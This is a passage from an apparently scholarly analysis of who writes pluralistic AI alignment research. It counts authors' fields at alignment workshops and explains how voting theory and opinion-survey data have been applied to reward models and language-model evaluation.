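The programme for NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* names authors for 42 papers, all with at least two authors, but it omits at least three accepted papers that each have a single author. Kasirzadeh's *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) asks who has the authority to choose the values, Caputo's *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) is about legal theory, and Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) is about voting theory.

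With these three added, there are 45 papers with 238 author names in total. Eighteen people wrote two papers each and two wrote three, so there are 216 different authors. The median team had five members and the largest had 20.

The programme prints names without affiliations. Affiliations printed elsewhere are enough to code every author on four papers. Caputo lists the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and gives a Harvard Law School email address, which puts him in "other". Qiu lists Peking University and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a computing institute. Kasirzadeh is coded as philosophy. The fourth paper is by Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine, who all listed computing affiliations on earlier papers. Three of these four are the solo papers, so the four are not representative of the rest.

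For the other 41 papers, counting authors well known to come from outside computing gives a minimum number for each field.

| Field group, by training or post | Different authors (of 216) | Papers with at least one (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and political theory | at least 2 (1%) | at least 3 (7%) |
| Empirical political science | at least 1 (0.5%) | at least 1 (2%) |
| Other social and behavioural science | at least 5 (2%) | at least 5 (11%) |
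| Law | at least 1 (0.5%) | at least 1 (2%) |
| Everyone else, mostly computing | at most 207 (96%) | at most 43 (96%) |

The two philosophers are Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote a paper with seven others, and David Danks, who has a doctorate in philosophy and wrote with one colleague. The political scientist is Colin Irwin of Liverpool, who uses opinion polls in peace negotiations. The five in the next row are the cognitive scientists Levine and Max Kleiman-Weiner, the psychologist Micah Goldwater, the economist Glen Weyl, and Lisa Schirch, who studies peacebuilding. These codes are based on training where possible. A count by printed affiliation would be lower, because Levine would be coded as computing and Weyl, who works at Microsoft, as unknown.

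The floor surely misses some people. Several authors come from operations research or business schools, and a doctoral student in philosophy or politics would be easy to overlook. But even if 30 of the 207 turned out to work outside computing, computing would still have 82% of the authors. Philosophy would need nine more people to reach 5%.

Restoring the solo papers raises the share of papers with a philosopher as an author from 5% (two of 42) to 7% (three of 45). Philosophers' share of authors stays at 1%, because Kasirzadeh was already on the list as a co-author. Omitting solo papers undercounts philosophers more than others because they write alone so often, and any further missing solo philosophy paper would raise the paper share by about two points.

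The difference between 1% and 7% is mostly due to team size. One paper has 20 authors, while the table's four non-computing rows contain nine people combined. Those nine are spread over nine different papers, a fifth of the total. A computer scientist at the poster session would therefore have had a fair chance of coming across a paper co-written by someone from another field, but only a small chance of coming across one co-written by a philosopher.

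### What the computing authors borrowed

Some of the other 36 papers used ideas from outside computing, which an author count can't show. The best examples are two papers that the organisers chose for contributed talks, which are short slots for accepted papers. One, by Qiu, applies voting theory to machine learning and is listed as NeurIPS's *Representative Social Choice* (2024). It also won the workshop's best paper award and is now in press at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The other, which Kasirzadeh co-wrote, is listed as NeurIPS's *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024). Democracy and voting were therefore prominent at the workshop, even though few political scientists were there.

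In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine compare two rules for combining the preferences of people who want different things. They call adding up everyone's values utilitarian and multiplying them contractualist. The product ranks plans in the same order as the geometric mean in the roadmap, which Moore and Choi also co-wrote, so it penalizes a plan more heavily than the sum does for leaving one person badly off. The paper passes the use test because its experiment depends on the two moral theories, though two computer scientists and a cognitive scientist wrote it.

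*PAL*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, borrows the ideal point model from attitude measurement. The model assumes that each person has a favourite position and likes an option more the closer it is. Psychologists developed it, and political scientists use it to place legislators on a left-right scale. If one person's ideal point is 2 and another's is 4, and the two available answers are at 1 and 5, the first person prefers the answer at 1 and the second the answer at 5. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't match both preferences. PAL learns people's positions from their choices, and also learns what they have in common. The method depends on the ideal point model, so social science passes the use test. Political theory isn't involved.

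Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak present *Plurals*, a software library in which several language models, optionally playing different people, deliberate on a task while a moderator summarises. They reject the aim of a neutral "view from nowhere", a phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous, and describe their alternative as pluralism in how the participants interact. The software consists of rules for this interaction, so its design depends on an idea about deliberation but not on Nagel's phrase.

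Other papers did not depend on political thought. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree when they compare two answers, and found that most of the disagreements conflict with the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. They also found that standard reward models couldn't distinguish a preference that every rater shared from one that only a majority held. One such model is Bradley-Terry, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that one answer beats the other. An engineer could have found this by looking closely at the data, without having heard of value pluralism, the idea from which the borrowing account says the subject arose.

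Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, extend the roadmap's scheme with temporal pluralism, in which a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. For example, a canteen with one hot dish a day could serve the vegetarians' choice on some days and the meat-eaters' on others, which could treat both groups fairly over a month even though it would fail somebody each day. Taking turns is an ancient way of sharing power, but Klassen and colleagues draw on recent research on measuring fairness over time. Lu and Van Kleek (2024), in *Model Plurality*, consider many models rather than one. They classify the ways to make models less alike by whether developers would intervene in the data, the architecture, the later training or the wider market.

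*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), the only paper with a political scientist among its authors, is about public opinion. Members of the public set the goals for a model, and experts turned those goals into rules for its behaviour. Irwin and Schirch were co-authors, as was Amy Zhang, one of the workshop's organisers.

### The fields the organisers invited

ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* was meant to bring together people from AI safety, political philosophy, social science and human-computer interaction, according to its official abstract. Its organising committee includes people from AI safety and human-computer interaction but nobody from political philosophy or social science, the two fields outside computing.

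The 2026 call for papers is broader still. Of its 14 suggested topics, two are in philosophy, three each in machine learning, human-computer interaction and the social sciences, two in policy studies and one in applications. Half therefore come under philosophy, social science or policy. At least 4% of the 2024 authors came from those fields or from law, and the true share is probably not several times higher. This compares what the organisers hoped for in one year with the response in another, and the two editions may have attracted different people. There is no strong reason to expect a big change, though, because the second edition had the same kind of host and several of the same organisers.

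The headings also suggest how the organisers think of philosophy, under which they list two topics: definitions and frameworks for pluralistic alignment, and ethical considerations in aligning AI with diverse values. Most of what a political theorist would recognise is under other headings. Democratic processes for deciding which values go into AI systems are under policy studies. Ways of reaching consensus and aggregating views, the subject of social choice theory, are under the social sciences. So is the question of what to do when a pluralistic system represents values that offend some cultural groups. This is a question about toleration, one of the oldest in liberal political philosophy. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, and nobody would reject a paper for having the wrong heading, but a theorist skimming the philosophy topics might not realise that the organisers wanted work in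 their field.

The organisers also write that they will draw "inspiration from established governance mechanisms and consensus-building practices". The technical work they list covers collecting preferences, developing algorithms that balance several stakeholders, and designing how people interact with AI. Even if the governance mechanisms set the agenda and the technical work implements it, as a defender of the theorist account could fairly argue, the people who choose the mechanisms are all computer scientists.

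### What the rules ask of a philosopher

The call for the 2026 workshop appears on 22 March, and the deadline is 8 May. A philosopher who sees the call that day and has finished a 10,000-word article on who may legitimately choose an AI system's values would have 47 days to submit.

The submission must have four to eight pages in ICML's template, excluding references and appendices. In the template's two columns of small type, eight pages without figures hold roughly 6,000 to 7,000 words. Articles in philosophy journals are often longer, so about a third of this one would have to be cut or moved into an appendix, which busy reviewers may not read. These requirements aren't unusual. SoLaR's *Call for Papers*, for another workshop at NeurIPS in 2024, allowed only five pages, although it also asked for philosophical examinations of concepts in alignment and safety. The NeurIPS (2024) template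 for the main conference allowed nine pages and limited the abstract to one paragraph. These formats suit a method, a table of results and a short discussion. An argument that considers objections one at a time is harder to shorten, because removing an objection weakens the argument.

At least one author of each submission must also agree to review for the workshop, an ICML policy that the organisers adopted because they had received so many papers. Each paper gets at least three reviewers, so if every paper supplied only one, each reviewer would write at least three reviews on average. A team of twelve can give the job to whoever has time, but a philosopher who writes alone has to do it personally. Most of the papers would probably be technical, so the philosopher might be asked to judge a training method.

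The philosopher learns on 22 May whether the paper has been accepted. If it has, it goes on the workshop's website but is non-archival, meaning that it doesn't count as published. Computer scientists can therefore get comments at a workshop and then submit the same work to a conference or journal, as Qiu did. Philosophers can likewise send the article to a journal, but a hiring or promotion committee in philosophy is likely to give little credit for a poster, whereas a doctoral student in machine learning can put a workshop paper on their CV and expect colleagues to know what it means.

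Caputo's next article on the subject, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), on what judging and alignment have in common, appeared in a law journal, the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. A count of papers at AI venues alone would include his workshop paper but leave out this article.

Attending the 2026 workshop requires a trip to Seoul. The timetable published in June had four 45-minute keynotes and, for accepted papers, a single 90-minute poster session combined with the coffee break. Unlike the 2024 programme, it had no contributed talks. Philosophers usually present by giving a talk and then taking questions at length, and many have probably never made a poster.

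None of this keeps philosophers out, and in some respects the organisers have made it easy to take part. They accept position papers, policy papers and unfinished work, and they dropped the checklists that conferences often require. Four pages would be enough for one good argument. Kasirzadeh, who works in both fields, wrote one paper alone and another with a team. The rules can explain part of why philosophy's share was 1% despite the open invitation, but they can't explain why economists, psychologists and political scientists were also rare. Those researchers write in teams more often and are used to reporting data in short papers, so the format should be easier for them. A simpler explanation for all of these groups is that few of their members attend machine learning conferences, read their mailing lists or gain much by appearing there.

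The keynotes are consistent with this. Invited speakers have no template, reviewer duty or page limit, and at least a quarter of them were philosophers.

### The newer workshops

In 2026 the topic also spread to conferences on computer vision and language processing. *Multimodal Alignment for a Pluralistic Society*, organised by MAPS (2026), took place on 3 June at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. It covered systems that handle images and video as well as text. Its organisers argue that these systems default to Western perspectives. They invited researchers from computer vision, language processing, human-computer interaction, the social sciences and the humanities, but didn't name philosophy or political science. Papers could be up to four pages long, half the maximum at ICML, and all accepted papers were to be presented as posters.

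Entrants in the workshop's competition had to "translate" an image for another culture, as film-makers do when they adapt a scene for a foreign audience. The task shows that the organisers had in mind pluralism between countries and cultures, which calls for experts on those cultures. It gives political theorists little to do, because each audience can get its own image and no one has to settle a disagreement.

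The *Call for Papers* (2026) for the PANDORA Workshop at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, groups pluralistic alignment with older work on raters who disagree. It also asks for "governance, policy, and normative analysis of alignment under disagreement", one of the few invitations outside the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop that a political theorist could answer directly.

The closest parallel to the ICML event is the First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs, or PlurVA-LLM, planned for 10 November 2026 at AACL, the Asia-Pacific conference on language processing, in Zhuhai, China. In its second call for papers, ACL (2026) lists eight organisers from Tianjin University (two), the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (two), Lisbon, Macau, Singapore and Riverside in California. As at ICML, the list omits their departments, but most are known for research in language processing,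 and none is known as a philosopher or social scientist. None of them organised either edition of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, so they are a separate group, though also from computing.

The workshop's call invites people from social science and philosophy along with language processing, machine learning and AI safety. Only one of its eight topics, the theoretical foundations of pluralistic value alignment, is an obvious fit for a philosopher. The call also says that most existing work aligns models to generic safety or to a single core value, and it equates the latter with "value monism". Philosophers use the term differently, for the view that there is only one basic value, such as happiness. A model trained on averaged ratings isn't monist in that sense, because the raters may have cared about honesty, kindness and many other things.

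PlurVA-LLM's rules suit a philosopher better than ICML's, because there are several ways in.

| Route | Length | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML workshop, 2026 | 4–8 pages | Anonymous, at least three reviewers | Listed on the website, not archival |
| PlurVA-LLM, archival | Up to 8 pages (long) or 4 (short) | Anonymous, or existing reviews from the field's shared reviewing system | Published in the ACL Anthology |
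| PlurVA-LLM, extended abstract | 2–4 pages | Anonymous | Presented, not archival |
| PlurVA-LLM, work published elsewhere | No limit | For fit to the theme only | Presented, not archival |

The last route would solve most of the imaginary philosopher's problems. Someone with an article in a philosophy journal could present it at full length, without anonymising it or fitting it to a template. This route wouldn't help with the cost of travel, though the workshop will be hybrid. The deadline for papers was 15 August, but we won't know whether any philosophers took this route until the programme appears.

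PlurVA-LLM (2026) also has a competition, on value judgements in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Entrants build a single system that receives a scenario and a country's name and must give the answer that best fits the preferences recorded for that country. In the roadmap's terms, this is steerable pluralism with the country as the attribute. The Chinese questions are everyday dilemmas, and the Indonesian ones are based on Pancasila, the five principles of Indonesia's state philosophy. The Pancasila part passes the use test, since the dilemmas would be different without it. But Pancasila is a political doctrine that the state teaches its citizens, so a model that follows it closely may represent the Indonesian state better than it represents Indonesians who disagree with it. The Sri Lankan questions are in English and Sinhala. Tamil is also an official language there, and the country fought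 a civil war partly over the position of its Tamil minority, so the choice of languages affects whose judgements count as Sri Lankan. Political scientists who study these countries would probably have raised both points early, and the organisers ask for help from social science in their call.

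## Social choice theorists and their case for voting theory in alignment

Social choice theorists made their case to alignment researchers mostly at their own meetings. The best-known statement of that case is a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) published at the same ICML as the roadmap. They argue that developers who train a model on conflicting human judgements already combine preferences, but in a way that is hard to see and often flawed. Voting theory is meant to make the choice of method explicit.

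### Twelve authors and a workshop in Berkeley

Six of the twelve authors list computing affiliations. Vincent Conitzer and Emanuel Tewolde are in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, Rachel Freedman and Stuart Russell are in computer science at Berkeley, and Nathan Lambert and Hailey Schoelkopf work at AI research institutes. Four list philosophy departments: Wesley Holliday and Milan Mossé at Berkeley, Eric Pacuit at Maryland, and Bob Jacobs at Ghent. William Zwicker lists mathematics at Union College, and Jobst Heitzig lists a climate research institute in Potsdam, so both count as "other".

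Philosophy accounts for 33% of the authors, compared with none on the roadmap and 8% on *Value Kaleidoscope*. The share is a little lower by doctorate, because Pacuit's is in computer science. Holliday and Pacuit are also logicians who prove theorems about voting, which is fairly different from studying justice or legitimacy.

Most of the group met at the first workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI), which Conitzer, Heitzig and Holliday organised at Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. The 27 named participants include all of the paper's twelve authors except Russell, Jacobs and Tewolde. The other participants include the economist Marcus Pivato, the philosopher Thomas Icard and the political scientist Elizabeth Maggie Penn, who works on social choice. A month later, Conitzer (2024) drew on the workshop in a talk at a symposium on AI and mathematics.

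### Three raters who go round in a circle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a town should spend a windfall, and the model produces three answers. One recommends a park, one a library and one a clinic. Three raters rank them:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Clinic | Park | Library |
| Chloe | Library | Clinic | Park |

Three raters are comparing three answers. Ana and Ben prefer the park to the library, Ana and Chloe prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Chloe prefer the clinic to the park. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preference is circular, so whichever answer we put first, two of the three raters prefer the same other answer. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three abstract alternatives.

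A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences. To agree with the majority on every pair, it would have to score the park above the library, the library above the clinic, and the clinic above the park. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

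The usual reward model, Bradley-Terry, fits a score to every answer even when the raters' preferences form a cycle. If the raters compare every pair equally often, each of the three answers wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts an even split on each pair, although the real split is two to one. Equal rewards also don't change which answers the language model tends to give, so if it tended to recommend parks before the ratings, it still will.

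The result is worse if the raters never compare the park with the clinic. The model learns that the park beats the library by odds of two to one and that the library beats the clinic by the same odds. It multiplies these odds and predicts that the park beats the clinic by four to one, or 80% of the time, when the true figure is one in three.

How often this happens is less certain. In simulations with three answers, Liu and colleagues found a cycle in about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings. They also proved that with at least three raters, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. But their proofs assume that rankings are equally likely or drawn from a fairly even random process, and people agree much more than that on many questions. A cycle may also be harmless. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth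 beats each of them, so the group still has a clear favourite.

### The voting rule already inside RLHF

When there is no obvious winner, the result depends on the rule. Conitzer and colleagues show this with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's win over B, so B wins.

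Standard RLHF approximates the Borda count. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out the proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. Borda rewards answers that do fairly well against everything, which can favour bland answers over those that some raters love and others hate. Developers who first reduce the raters' judgements on each pair to a majority verdict are using Copeland's rule instead, probably in most cases without thinking of this step as choosing a voting rule. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

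Conitzer and colleagues propose making explicit how people's judgments are combined. In their "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback," several people rank the same answers, and a stated voting rule merges the rankings before they are used to train the reward model. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative sample. The roadmap's welfare function similarly combines ratings in its jury benchmark.

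Voting theory also supplies tests for choosing among rules. One is independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-copy of an option not affect whether any other option wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. This test matters for chatbots because they often produce near-identical answers, and Borda fails it badly.

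Another test is whether people gain by exaggerating. If two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly gives it 3, the average is 5. The third rater can pull the average down to 4 by claiming 0, but the median stays at 6 either way.

Social choice theory easily passes the use test, since without it the proposal has no merging step and no reason to prefer one rule to another. But the theory doesn't determine which rule to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator, so every rule has some drawback. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the norms of democratic voting, such as counting everyone equally, should apply when people train an AI system. That question belongs to political theory, but they don't rely on any political theorist's answer to it.

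### Generative Social Choice

Voting rules normally choose from a fixed list of options, but a language model can write new ones. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to summarise public opinion. Six of its seven authors list Harvard and one lists Cornell. None names a department, so all seven count as "unknown" by affiliation, though their published work is in computer science.

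Fish and colleagues' process turns many people's written opinions into a short slate of statements that represents them proportionally. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If 20 or more participants would all rate some statement 5 or higher, whether or not anyone has written it, at least one of them must be matched to a statement in the slate that they rate 5 or higher. Fish and colleagues call this requirement balanced justified representation. They proved that their process meets it if the language model can perfectly predict how each person would rate a statement and always write the statement that best suits a given group.

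Because real models are imperfect, the researchers also ran a trial on abortion policy. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. The process produced five statements from the views of 100 US residents, and the researchers assigned a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The five statements evidently covered most of the range of opinion, but the trial didn't test whether people on opposite sides would accept any of them as a joint decision.

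The guarantee combines two of the roadmap's targets. The slate covers several views, as an Overton-pluralistic answer does, and gives each view space in proportion to its support. The algorithm's goal comes from the political idea of proportional representation, so the paper passes the use test. Fish and colleagues got this idea through mathematical work on electing committees.

### Who connected voting theory to alignment first

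Fish and colleagues published their first version in September 2023, before the roadmap, and others had made the connection earlier. Conitzer and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on building ethical principles into systems for collective decisions, by the psychologist Joshua Greene, the philosopher John Tasioulas (later a co-author of *Value Kaleidoscope*) and three computer scientists. Halpern and colleagues cite 2018 work on social choice and value alignment by Mahendra Prasad, who studied political science at Berkeley and took part in the 2023 workshop.

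Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was early to criticize proposals to derive an AI system's values from those of humanity as a whole, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. In a follow-up, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), he warned that someone could manipulate society's values to change the system's.

These early contributors came from several fields, as the convergence account predicts. The position paper's references also support that account, since they don't include the roadmap, *Value Kaleidoscope*, Rawls, Berlin or Tocqueville. The position paper and the roadmap share some sources, including Gabriel's 2020 paper on values and alignment, but the two groups seem to have reached the subject separately.

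### Philosophers who run the workshops

The SC4AI series is the clearest case so far of philosophers having some control over a venue. Conitzer, Heitzig and Holliday organised the 2023 meeting, the 2024 meeting at a European AI conference and the February 2026 meeting in Paris. Pacuit joined them for the 2025 meeting in Detroit. Two of these four organisers are in philosophy departments, compared with none of the fourteen organisers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop.

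The format also suits philosophers better. The 2024 meeting had about 40 registered participants, according to Heitzig, with twelve plenary talks, discussions and break-out groups over two days. However, the suggested topics are mostly formal, such as training on collective feedback and the formal representation of values, and don't include who has the authority to decide.

Philosophers run the Paris meeting, but few of its speakers are philosophers. Its *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26* lists six talks by 20 people. I would code only one of them, Sven Neth, as a philosopher. Neth is also the only person who wrote a talk alone, so philosophy has 5% of the authors and 17% of the talks. Heitzig is the only one of the position paper's authors on the programme.

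### New papers, different authors

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 continue this line of work. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) wrote a sequel to *Generative Social Choice* that allows for errors by the language model and sets a word limit for the whole slate of statements. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view should fill nine-tenths of the words. Halpern and colleagues wrote their survey for SIGecom Exchanges, a periodical on economics and computation.

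In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) looked for ways of combining preferences that give nobody a reason to lie. One is a random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. In the town example, it would recommend the park, the library and the clinic each a third of the time.

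Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness as the voters, as Conitzer and colleagues had suggested. A reward model can then score answer B above answer A even though every principle favours A. They proved that this can still happen with several more flexible kinds of reward model, and that a suitable choice of training comparisons prevents it under idealised conditions. They write that a wave of technical results followed the position papers, though *Generative Social Choice* predates those papers.

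These four papers have 13 different authors. None lists a philosophy department, and none worked on the position paper. Three of them (Fish, Procaccia and Itai Shapira) had worked on *Generative Social Choice*. The share of philosophers therefore fell from one-third to zero, but four papers are a small sample, and all four are technical, while a position paper gives philosophers more to do.

Computer scientists outside these groups have also taken up the vocabulary of social choice, including Qiu at the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment Workshop. An and Du, who work in a computer science department, write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that many machine learning systems already carry out social choice without anyone examining the values involved.

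### Where to put a social choice theorist

Social choice spans several academic fields. Arrow was an economist, Holliday and Pacuit work in philosophy departments, and computer scientists have held a regular workshop on computational social choice since 2006. The position paper and *Generative Social Choice* have 19 authors between them, and at least nine had worked on voting or collective choice before. Five of these wrote the position paper (Conitzer, Heitzig, Holliday, Pacuit and Zwicker) and four wrote *Generative Social Choice* (Gölz, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia and Manuel Wüthrich). The breakdown of authors by field depends heavily on how those nine are classified.

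| Where the nine go | Philosophy and political theory | Computing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own department or published field | 4 (21%) | 13 (68%) | 2 (11%) |
| All to political theory | 11 (58%) | 8 (42%) | 0 |
| All to computing | 2 (11%) | 17 (89%) | 0 |

On the position paper alone, political theory has four, seven or two of the twelve authors.

The theorist account fits this work well if the nine are political theorists, because then theorists wrote most of it, their ideas determine its methods, and they run the workshops. If the nine are computer scientists, the papers look like the work of computing researchers applying a mathematical tool their own field has used for years.

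Social choice theorists could reasonably be grouped with either political theorists or computer scientists. They share with political theorists the question of how a group that disagrees can decide fairly, and with computer scientists the use of axioms, proofs and algorithms. But while a theorem can show that a voting rule ignores clones or rewards lying, it can't show that the people bound by the rule have reason to accept it. Coding by department is the least arbitrary option because it doesn't require deciding which field social choice belongs to. It gives philosophy a minority share of the authorship, all of it on one of the two papers, which fits the convergence account better than either of its rivals.

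## Political scientists, opinion surveys and preference data

Voting rules need people's preferences as an input, and political scientists have spent decades collecting preferences through surveys. The roadmap's distributional target, a model that matches the spread of answers in a population, depends on such data. For ways to measure the match, Sorensen and colleagues cite three earlier papers, all of which compared language models with survey respondents. Half of one paper's authors were political scientists, and the other two papers apparently had no political scientists among their authors.

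### Giving a model a voter's background

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) asked whether a language model could stand in for people in survey research. The journal *Political Analysis* published the paper in 2023. Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and Joshua Gubler list affiliations in political science at Brigham Young University, while Nancy Fulda, David Wingate and Christopher Rytting list computer science there. Rytting later worked on the roadmap.

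Argyle and colleagues thought that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, contained many biases rather than the single one usually assumed in discussions of biased AI. They expected a suitable prompt to bring out the biases of a particular group. Using answers from real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, they wrote a short first-person description of each person, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they compared its choice with the respondent's.

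Silicon sampling takes people's backgrounds from a survey to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't typical voters. Suppose that 70% of the people who wrote a model's training text are young, but only 40% of voters are. If 30% of young people and 60% of older people vote Republican, the model by itself would put the Republican share at 39%, whereas a sample with the right ages gives 48%. The correction only works if the model is right about how each age group votes.

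GPT-3's estimates were close to the vote shares that respondents reported. The average probability it gave to a vote for Trump in 2016 was 43.2%, and 47.7% of respondents reported voting for him. For Romney in 2012, the figures were 39.1% and 40.4%. In 2020, after the model's training data ended, it overestimated Trump's share, at 47.2% against 41.2%. The vote it predicted matched the individual respondent's in 85% to 89% of cases.

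Much of this success came from party loyalty, since the descriptions included the person's party. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, whose votes are easy to predict. Among pure independents in 2020 it matched 53%, little better than chance.

Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 list words describing Democrats and Republicans. When 2,873 people judged the lists, they thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Running that study on GPT-3 cost $29, and Argyle and colleagues recommend silicon samples for trying out survey questions cheaply before asking people. They present a research tool for social scientists and don't discuss how an AI system should treat users who disagree.

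Political scientists also published some of the strongest doubts about the method. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (*Political Analysis*, 2024) found that ChatGPT's ratings of social groups had averages close to those in the ANES but varied less than real people's ratings. A researcher who only wants an average might tolerate this, but it is a serious failure for distributional pluralism, which requires a model to match the spread of people's views.

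### Polls as a test of the model

Six months after *Out of One, Many* first appeared, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) reversed its approach in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using surveys to study language models. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. One of their three ways of prompting a model with a group's identity follows Argyle and colleagues' method in the earlier paper.

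The six authors list their universities, Stanford and Columbia, but not their departments. Three have computer science email addresses, two more publish mainly in machine learning, and the sixth, Cinoo Lee, publishes in psychology. They also thank Hazel Markus, a social psychologist at Stanford, for early discussions about using surveys to study values in language models.

Santurkar and colleagues compared a model's answers with the public's using a measure that accounts for the order of the options. Suppose the options, in order, are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", and everyone polled chooses the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks the last is three steps away and scores 0. Many standard measures would treat the two models as equally wrong.

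On this measure, each of the 60 groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to widen the gap, and it moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. One of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, though actual Democrats' views are more varied. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little but did not eliminate any of the disparities between groups.

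*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that asks people in many countries about their beliefs. All 18 authors list only Anthropic, the AI company, so their fields count as unknown by affiliation. One of them, Amanda Askell, has a doctorate in philosophy, and the contribution statement credits her with feedback on drafts.

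The one model tested, Anthropic's own, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a given country would answer did bring them closer to that country's, but sometimes the model relied on a stereotype. About 31% of Russians in the survey said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42.1% said that it was acceptable. Prompted to answer as a Russian, the model answered "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time.

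### Surveys without their makers

Both datasets depend on work by survey researchers who are not among the authors. Durmus and colleagues cite the World Values Survey under ten names, including the political scientists Ronald Inglehart, Pippa Norris and Christian Welzel, and note that Pew bears no responsibility for their analysis. Pew and the World Values Survey release their data for others to use, and a citation is the normal form of credit, so political scientists can be essential to a paper even when their share of its authors is zero.

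Alignment researchers continue to reuse survey data. The roadmap's experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which other researchers had compiled from existing surveys. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) used 14 rounds of the same Pew panel and the World Values Survey. Two of its authors list an AI institute and a school of computing in Singapore as affiliations, and the third is independent. Their method creates many simulated respondents with varied traits, then weights them so that their combined answers match the real totals. Unlike in silicon sampling, the simulated respondents don't need to match the population in age or income.

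Wang and colleagues say this approach takes inspiration from revealed preference theory, the economic theory that infers what people want from what they choose. They add that they use "revealed" only in a weak sense, and that no result relies on the theory's axioms. By their own account, then, economics fails the use test, while survey research passes because the polls supply the totals to match.

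The surveys also have limits. Durmus and colleagues warn that the questions weren't designed to evaluate language models, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes in conversation. A survey also records only the disagreements its writers choose to ask about. If Pew doesn't ask about an issue that divides Americans, a model can misrepresent their views on it and still score well on OpinionQA.

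### A new sample of users

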